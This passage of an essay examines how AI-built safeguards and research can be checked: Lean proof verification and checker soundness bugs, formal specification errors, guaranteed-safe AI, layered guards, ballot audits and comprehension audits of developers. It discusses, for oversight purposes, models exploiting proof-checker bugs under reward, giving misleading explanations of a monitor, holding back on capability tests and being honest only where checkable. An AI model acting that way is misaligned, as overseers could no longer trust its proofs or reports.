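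Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that he was concerned about the more than half without a Lean proof, and expected some of those to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data. It had taken more care in August with a much smaller batch. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI wrote that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that it took responsibility for their correctness.

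A Lean proof saves human referees from checking every step, but they still have to decide whether a result is new and matters. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works extensively with Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reported.

People can be confident that a result is true and still learn almost nothing from it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct, but James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

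A company could rely for a while on a true but unexplained theorem about its safeguard. Whenever the code changed, the company could ask an AI for a new proof and run the checker again. But if the AI failed to find one, engineers who had never understood the old proof would struggle to tell whether the change was unsafe or the AI had just missed a valid argument. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reported that an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI developers recommends formal proofs wherever possible, but holds that people still have to understand and collectively check the results.

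None of this is possible when a developer keeps the proof to itself. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147-page argument while five physicists considered what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

### Whether the checked statement is the intended one

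The Navier–Stokes announcement came with a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for software to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two do not match.

In a small first example, ChatGPT was asked to write in Lean a faulty argument that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true because *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), but the argument used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is 1. ChatGPT silently used the correct factors and produced a valid Lean proof. The checker accepted the proof, but the argument that people would read was still wrong.

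In the Navier–Stokes paper, one step bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it proves less. Another step has a different bound and a different argument in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof is no evidence that the paper's argument is right, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI answered that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

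A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true may not mind if the explanation doesn't match the proof. The mismatch would matter more for a safeguard, because engineers use an explanation to predict what will happen when they change something. An AI could give them a correct proof that a monitor works and a plausible document that gives a different reason why it works. They would then plan their changes around the document, and the proof checker could not detect the mismatch.

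An error in the theorem's formal statement is worse, because the checker may then verify the wrong claim. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that an agent can't overspend its budget. She writes that the budget minus the spending is never below zero, and declares both amounts as natural numbers, which can't be negative. Lean therefore evaluates 30 − 50 as 0. Her statement is true however much the agent spends, and an AI could prove it instantly. She should have written that the spending is never more than the budget.

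The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* say the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee is that the statement means what the mathematician meant. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list discussion with Matthias Schmalz and others that he had never seen a faulty checker spoil a piece of work, but had seen unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties spoil many.

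Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They rank this task as harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop and is already unsolvable in general. Their result covers all possible texts, so people can still get one particular statement right. Two engineers could independently write the formal statement from the same plain-language requirement, then ask an AI for a checked proof that their versions are equivalent. If the AI can't find a proof, the engineers have a disagreement to investigate. If it finds one, both engineers could still have made the same mistake, so a third person might try the statement on cases where she already knows the answer, such as an agent that spends 50 from a budget of 30.

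### Faults in the checkers

A checker can have bugs too. The dangerous kind is a soundness bug, which makes the checker accept a false statement. In Lean's logic, a contradiction can be used to prove anything, so one such bug can undermine every theorem the checker accepts. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a second checker for Lean, reports that soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where a developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

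People found several bugs in the summer of 2026, with help from AI. On 22 July, Lean's release note credited Patrick Hulin and the model GPT-5.6 Sol with discovering a bug in the core checker. The bug was not very serious, because an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the checker, and anyone who could do that already had cruder ways to cheat.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved or disproved it. Lean accepted the false disproof because its checker skipped part of an unusual kind of definition. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker,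 because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. These details come from the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as quoted by the forum user skybrian. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a reduced version of the proof. They also had to fix Lean4Lean, because its code for handling such definitions was ported from Lean, so using it as a second checker had given no protection against this bug. In their note on the fix, the developers warned that the bug also got past comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from people who might cheat, and advised anyone who faces malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

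In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the proof checker Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traced the error to a function outside Lean's core checker that cuts up text. The company had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Paulson's experience came from a time when people wrote the proofs, and few of them were looking for holes in the checker. But if a developer rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, training will also reward the model for exploiting a bug in the checker. The Collatz case shows that one proof can get past two checkers at once.

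Defenders also have an advantage, because a checker stays small while the proofs it checks grow. Every bug they fix makes all future checks safer. The public Lean Kernel Arena compares many independent checkers, written in languages including Rust, C++, Haskell and assembly. A company with an important proof could run several of them, preferably ones whose developers did not copy one another's code, and investigate any disagreement.

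### Demanding proofs from AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want to extend proof from programs like seL4 to powerful AI. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes building such AI so that it provably meets requirements that people specify, and argues that no other path guarantees safe control. People would not have to understand the AI, because they could require it to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and block any action that came without one.

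*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

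Suppose an AI steers a warehouse vehicle. The specification might be that the vehicle can always stop before it hits anything, and the world model would include how well it brakes. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is 2 metres at a speed of 4 metres per second and a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared. If the AI can prove that nothing will come within 2 metres of the moving vehicle, the vehicle is safe according to the model. But on a wet floor where the brakes are half as effective, the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop, so it may hit somebody even though the proof is valid.

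Dalrymple and colleagues would answer that the model need not be complete and can err on the side of caution. If engineers assume the floor is always wet, the vehicle has to slow to about 2.8 metres per second to stop within 2 metres. The company loses some speed, but the guarantee then covers both wet and dry floors, though not oily ones.

This answer is less convincing for harms that depend on what people do. To prove that an AI's advice will never help anyone build a weapon, engineers would need a model of everyone who might read it and of what they already know. If they assumed the worst about every reader, the AI would have to refuse most questions about chemistry. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects earlier doubts of this kind. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was not convinced that provably safe general AI is feasible, and pointed out that a proof based on current physics might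 become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Others quoted in the paper expect that nobody will be able to prove anything interesting about an extremely complex system. That objection applies more to proofs about an AI's inner workings than to Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs about single actions, which could be simple even if the AI is complex.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) called the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, and kept that judgement in their June 2025 revision. AI systems have since become far better at writing proofs, so the labour that limited seL4 is a weaker objection than it was. But the mathematics results of 2026 are not evidence that anyone has a world model good enough for a general-purpose AI, because mathematical problems come with exact definitions. For a warehouse or a biology laboratory,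 somebody has to invent the definitions and check them against reality. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed to develop tools for this work.

### Guards simple enough to understand

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a more modest approach: trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers understand. The most critical conventional systems have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testers would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that, so engineers rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for AI but feasible for a small guard that limits what the AI can do.

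The warehouse vehicle could carry a laser range finder that cuts the motor whenever anything comes within stopping distance. This guard does not have to recognise a person, so it needs no AI, and an engineer can test it with a cardboard box.

A self-driving car is harder to guard because it can't stop for every object near the road. Its guard has to distinguish a lamp post from a pedestrian about to cross, which currently requires AI. Bloomfield and Rushby would put another guard around that one, either simpler or of a different design, and keep adding guards until the last layer is conventional engineering. In a car, that layer might only ensure that the brakes respond, so the passengers' safety would still depend partly on the AI that recognises pedestrians.

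Guards can also work as designed and still contribute to an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby list the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among failures that often arise from unexpected interactions between components, sometimes even when each component meets its requirements. So even if each guard is simple, someone has to understand how the guards, the AI and the people around them interact.

An AI developer could use similar guards. A bank can refuse payments from an agent's account above a fixed sum, a network device can pass data in only one direction, and a timer can cut the power to a group of computers unless a person resets it each morning. These guards are blunt and will sometimes stop useful work, but their owners can understand them without asking an AI.

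### Counting votes without trusting the machine

Election officials can check a computer's result without a proof or any knowledge of the program. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, called a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

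If a touchscreen voting machine stores votes only in memory and a bug moves votes from one candidate to another, officials have nothing to compare the total with. They can check the total from a scanner that counts paper ballots by having people count the same ballots by hand, which doesn't require the scanner's source code or a reproducible build.

Counting every ballot again would be slow, so officials can use a risk-limiting audit. They examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, and if they never get it, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Colorado has run such audits statewide since 2017.

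Suppose a scanner reports that Alice beat Bob by 55 per cent to 45, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. In a ballot-polling audit, the auditors start with a score of 1 and draw a ballot at random. They multiply the score by 1.1 if the ballot is for Alice or by 0.9 if it is for Bob, then return the ballot and draw again. They stop and confirm the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

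If the reported result is right, the score grows by about half a per cent per ballot (half the square of the 0.1 margin). It therefore takes about 2 ln(20) / 0.1², or 600 ballots on average, to reach 20. That number is the same whether 20,000 people voted or 20 million.

If Alice actually tied or lost, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game. With a tie, half the draws multiply the score by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the auditors wrongly confirm Alice at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds whatever went wrong in the scanner, including deliberate fraud.

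Close elections need much larger samples, averaging about 60,000 ballots when the margin is 1 point. If officials can match each paper ballot to the scanner's record of it, they can compare the two instead. When there are no discrepancies, this takes only about 60 ballots at a 10-point margin and 600 at 1 point.

Checking an election result against paper ballots works only if officials store the ballots securely and the ballots show what the voters chose. Some machines print a ballot from the voter's choices on a screen, and a faulty one could print the wrong name. The printout gives voters an independent check on the machine if they read it. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard and colleagues ran a mock election in which the machines altered one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40 per cent of participants looked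 at the printout, and under 7 per cent reported the error to a poll worker.

### Safeguards with a short specification or an outside record

The code that restricts an AI agent's access is the best candidate for formal proof. Its specification can be as short as "no request goes through unless it is on the list", and engineers have proved something similar about seL4, a real operating system kernel. People still have to check that the list is right.

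Some safeguards have a record outside the AI's control that serves the same purpose as the paper ballots. A company can compare the spending an agent reports with the bank statement, or the amount of data it reports sending with the count from a simple meter on the outgoing cable. The meter can't distinguish stolen data from ordinary traffic, but if the agent reports 2 gigabytes and the meter shows 50, someone should investigate.

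To test whether a model can break into a network, testers can hide a long random code on the target machine. A scoring program then only has to compare the model's answer with the code. If they match, the model either broke in or found the code some other way. Unusual methods also count, whereas a more elaborate scoring program might miss them. But if the model doesn't produce the code, it may have been unable to break in or may have held back, and the comparison can't show which.

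Reviewing a random sample of agents' transcripts resembles a ballot audit, provided the log is complete and the agents can't edit it. However, election auditors want to know which candidate got more votes, so every ballot gives them some information. Reviewers looking for rare thefts learn very little from each harmless transcript, and they would also have to recognise a theft, which is much harder than reading a ballot.

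There is no complete specification of what a data-theft monitor should catch. An AI could prove that a monitor applies ten plain rules exactly as written, which would rule out many programming errors. But it could not prove that the rules cover every way to steal data, so engineers would still have to test the monitor with staged thefts.

People can check part of a model's honesty against outside records, by comparing its answers with known facts or its report of what it did with the log. But a model may tell the truth in every case people can check and lie in one they can't. Researchers also have no agreed way to read what a model believes or intends, so they can't yet specify "this model will not deceive its users" precisely enough for a checker to verify.

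Auditors have to combine test results with whatever they can learn about the model's internal workings, and use their own judgement. A company can rely less on that judgement by giving the model fewer permissions, because it can check the model's permissions much more reliably than its honesty.

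## Testing whether the people responsible still understand the work

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how often people step in, but not on whether their staff understand the results. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work. If those people fail, the company would have to pause every release that depends on that work.

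Regulators already examine airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators. Engineers understand how aircraft and reactors work better than they understand AI systems, so whoever designs an examination for AI developers also has to decide how much anyone can reasonably be expected to know.

### How an audit works

The auditors work inside the company for months and can see its code, plans and documents. They choose a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI wrote.

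Auditors pick some contributions for their importance, some because of warning signs such as a fall in review comments, and others at random. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. If they picked the contribution at random, they always examine the team. For other contributions, they can write a short report instead if the records show good understanding. They call the examination meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to learn what it doesn't know.

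The meeting lasts about ninety minutes. Engineers may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. They also have to say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person present has to answer each important question adequately. The required depth depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | Subjects |
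|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour, where nobody has to know more than the field does |

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case that the model Claude Fable drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that tries many training settings, scores the resulting models and passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks how the program scores a run that stops early, and the leader answers that it excludes the run. A colleague checks the code and finds that it instead fills in the missing measurements with the median of the completed runs. The program could therefore have selected a model from an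 unfinished run based partly on results that were never measured, and nobody knows whether it has. The team fails the audit, although someone had reviewed every change and all the automatic tests had passed.

A team can also receive a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing a gap in a less critical area. After a failure, the pause covers internal use as well as public release. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, which gives them less reason to bluff. When an expert on an important system leaves, colleagues who keep building on it have about two months to show that they have recovered that person's knowledge. NNSA discovered that it had lost such knowledge only when its new Fogbank turned out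 bad.

In another fictional case, an engineer sees a strange test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. He can't justify leaving out the first. His team still passes, because he noticed the anomaly, listed possible causes and understood the problem when the auditor pointed it out. The audit measures understanding, not the quality of the work, so a company still has to test the safeguard separately.

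### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. One random audit finds no failure with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* audits all find none with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up.

If the staff understand 75 per cent of the work and the auditors want to be 99 per cent sure of finding a failure, the formula gives 16.01, so the auditors need 17 audits. If the staff understand 95 per cent, the auditors need 90.

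| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

As with election ballots, the number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of contributions. If AI agents triple that total, 17 audits will still reveal that people don't understand a quarter of the contributions. This makes random audits unusually well suited to a company whose output grows faster than its staff.

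Random audits are much worse at finding a particular safeguard that nobody understands. Seventeen audits cover 8.5 per cent of 200 contributions but less than 1 per cent of 2,000. Auditors therefore have to deliberately select the most important safeguards for audit and use the random sample to follow the general trend.

The formula also assumes that the examination always exposes a lack of understanding. If it does so only half the time, finding a failure with 99 per cent probability takes 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors may also fail teams that do understand their work. If they wrongly fail one team in 20, then 17 audits of a company that understands all its work will produce at least one failure 58 per cent of the time. One failure is therefore a reason to look more closely, which is how Bodkin and colleagues would treat it. Seventeen passes are only moderately reassuring because, at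 95 per cent confidence, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16 per cent.

### Fewer comments for each line of code

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people pay less attention to code than they used to. They studied 224 organisations that develop AI and publish code on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes and can review each other's work line by line. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines a quarter in the first period and about 17,700 in the second.

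The share of changes that another person reviewed stayed near 80 per cent for changes with no detected use of AI. It was usually lower for changes with traces of AI, at 71 per cent in June 2026. This gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, so it may come from a few projects that produce many changes.

Comments fell much more than reviews. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per 1,000 lines. By June 2026 they wrote 1.8 on changes without detected AI and 1.4 on changes with it. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the changes without detected AI probably include much AI-written code.

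Longer changes account for much of the fall. Among changes without detected AI, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. Reviewers may be reading long changes less carefully. But the line counts also include automatically generated files, which few people would comment on anyway.

The number of comments is a weak measure of understanding even without this complication. A reviewer can understand a change and approve it without commenting, or paste in a comment that an AI wrote. Clear code also raises fewer questions, and comments come from reviewers, so they don't show what the author knows. Other studies differ on how much attention people give AI-written changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments on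 average than changes by people, whereas *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people made together with AI closed without explicit review.

Bodkin and colleagues would use such figures only to help auditors decide where to look. They warn that stable figures are not evidence of good understanding, and that worse figures do not prove it has declined.

### Twice as many changes at one company

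*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal company records to track 802 developers at an unnamed, medium-sized maker of business software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of all changes as AI-written.

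The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote something fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Human review declined because people had too much to read, not because they singled out AI's work for less attention. When He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with others of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments.

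Quality did not visibly decline. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not become a larger share of the total. He and his colleagues call the share of proposed changes that were merged "essentially flat", although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent.

These results are some of the better evidence that a company can cut human review without immediate harm. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, the automated reviewers may have replaced it well, or the harm may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects and don't measure how easy code is to maintain, so the results can rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a gradual one.

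Developers also revert a change only after somebody notices that it's bad, and faults in a monitor are easier to miss than faults in a business program. The study by He and colleagues did not test what the developers knew, so its figures don't show whether they still understood the code or had lost track of it. An oral examination could show which was true.

### A threshold for understanding

Examiners need a standard for how much understanding is enough. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this minimum the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". Someone who meets it can find errors behind plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning when a system fails, and recognise when work has to stop. Strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another. An engineer needs to know what a program assumes and how it can fail, but she doesn't have to remember the exact grammar of the programming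 language.

Lin and colleagues argue that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. In their account, AI makes up for what people don't know as long as everything is normal, and the gap appears only when something unusual happens and a person has to work out why. This is plausible, and resembles what happened to the pilots who lost track of their position without the navigation computer. But the paper doesn't measure where the threshold lies or whether oversight really fails suddenly. An engineer who understands thirty of a monitor's forty partial scores is probably more useful in an emergency than one who understands ten, which would make the decline gradual. A company can still set a pass mark, as examiners do in other subjects, even if people just below it are still partly competent.

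Bodkin and colleagues build on this idea by adding a procedure for deciding who examines whom, what stops after a failure and how a team can appeal. Lin and colleagues recommend having engineers diagnose a planted bug without AI, a useful test that an oral examination can leave out. Explaining how a program works and finding a fault in it are different skills, and an auditor of safeguards needs both.

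### The duty in European law

The EU's AI Act also requires some human understanding. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

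Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for the people overseeing a system in use to understand it, but it doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that understanding. Comprehension audits would instead question the people who build the system, often long before release. Legal scholars are still working out how to apply Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to tell whether oversight is effective, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines the difficulty of enforcing a requirement that people be aware of their own bias. Testing overseers would give a regulator firmer evidence than a training certificate, though the questions would have to suit a hospital or a border post rather than a research team.

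### Cost and rehearsed answers

Bodkin and colleagues estimate the time needed for a pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of the work would fail. Two auditors would work full time for about three months, or 1,000 hours in total, which is roughly 45 hours per audit. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours. A large AI developer could easily pay for this, but finding the auditors would be harder, because they have to know as much as the experts they question. At the same pace, 90 audits would take two auditors most of a year. Delayed releases would be the largest burden, but the pilot wouldn't measure them because a failed audit would not pause anything.

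Engineers could prepare for an audit by having an AI quiz them during the notice period. This matters little for the safeguard being audited, since a team that learns it thoroughly in three days will understand it. But the result would overstate how well engineers understand unaudited work. Auditors therefore ask unplanned follow-up questions and look for evidence of what the team knew when it approved the work. Written decision records are becoming weaker evidence because an AI can produce them as it works. Transcripts of the engineers' sessions with agents are stronger evidence because they show whether anyone questioned or corrected the agent.

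A short test may be able to detect a loss of understanding. In the developer trial by Shen and Tamkin, those who had used AI scored lower on a brief quiz, on average, than those who had not. Audits might also improve work that the auditors never examine. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked a machine's advice more carefully.

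### Auditors who rely on AI

An auditor with about a week to learn an unfamiliar system will probably ask an AI to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues allow this but require auditors to justify their verdicts from their own understanding. They would also have a review board watch for auditors who rely too much on AI.

The greater danger is that the auditor and the engineer have both learned from the same model. Suppose the model had wrongly told everyone that the program in the fictional case excludes unfinished runs. The leader would have repeated this, the auditor's notes would have agreed, and the team might have passed. An auditor can guard against this by testing some answers on the program itself, for example by giving it an unfinished run and looking at the score.

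### Who can afford to fail a company

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embed outside evaluators, but neither company has committed to having its staff's understanding tested. If comprehension auditors depended on a company's goodwill, they would be under even more pressure to be lenient than those evaluators, because a failed audit would stop a release, while a critical report would only embarrass the company. There are also few leading AI developers, so an auditing firm that lost one as a client would lose much of its market.

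The strongest remedy would be a law that requires the audits and stops the company from choosing its own auditor. It would also reduce competitive pressure, because rivals would face the same audits. Bodkin and colleagues reply that developers have their own reasons to avoid losing track of their systems, but they concede that common mandatory standards would work best.

Under a voluntary scheme, a company in a hurry could keep the audits but press for easier questions, and the published pass rate would stay the same or even improve. A review board that the company did not control could detect this by having new auditors grade recordings of old examinations.

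### What a pilot would have to show

Bodkin and colleagues report no trial and describe their grading rules as immature. In the pilot they propose, two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing grades. One criterion for success is that the auditors agree on at least 90 per cent of the grades for individual topics. This is a weak test if nearly everyone passes, because two auditors who each passed 95 per cent of topics at random would agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The pilot should measure how much agreement exceeds chance, as Goel and colleagues did when they compared language models.

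Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, they could not tell whether the staff understood everything or the examination didn't work. The auditors could find out by examining people known not to understand the work. The company could ask engineers from another team to study a contribution for the length of the notice period and then sit the examination as if they had built it. If the auditors passed most of them, the examination would be too easy to rehearse. The result would also supply the missing number in the sampling formula, the chance that an audit exposes a lack of understanding.

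Even a reliable examination might measure the wrong thing. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, someone would still have to show that teams that pass the examination are better at finding faults than teams that fail, for instance by planting faults in their safeguards a few months after the examination.

### When no expert can follow the work

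Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI's output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. If they are right, comprehension audits could be useful for some time. Once AI did produce such work, no one could pass an honest audit of it, and the company would have to give up the work or change the standard.

The table of required understanding exempts the inner workings of AI models, because nobody in the field can explain them. If an AI designed a training method that no researcher could follow, the team might argue that the method should be exempt too. Each such request could be reasonable, but granting them would make the audits cover less and less as AI improved. To prevent this, a company could commit in advance to exempting a subject only when other evidence replaced human understanding, such as a machine-checked proof of a property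 that people can read. Bodkin and colleagues would keep the requirement for human oversight until a developer had a strong safety case for doing without it.

If no expert can follow the work, auditors can't test whether a team fully understands it. They could test narrower knowledge instead. Engineers who can't follow a monitor's scoring may still be able to explain what it has to catch, how they chose the thefts they staged to test it, and what result would make them switch it off. Lin and colleagues similarly advise organisations that can't keep people above the threshold to automate less, narrow the person's role, or give the responsibility to someone who can meet the threshold.

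A pass would then mean that the team understood the evidence about the monitor, not the monitor itself, and the audit report would have to make this clear. Somebody would still need to know enough about data theft to design the staged thefts without help from the model that wrote the monitor.
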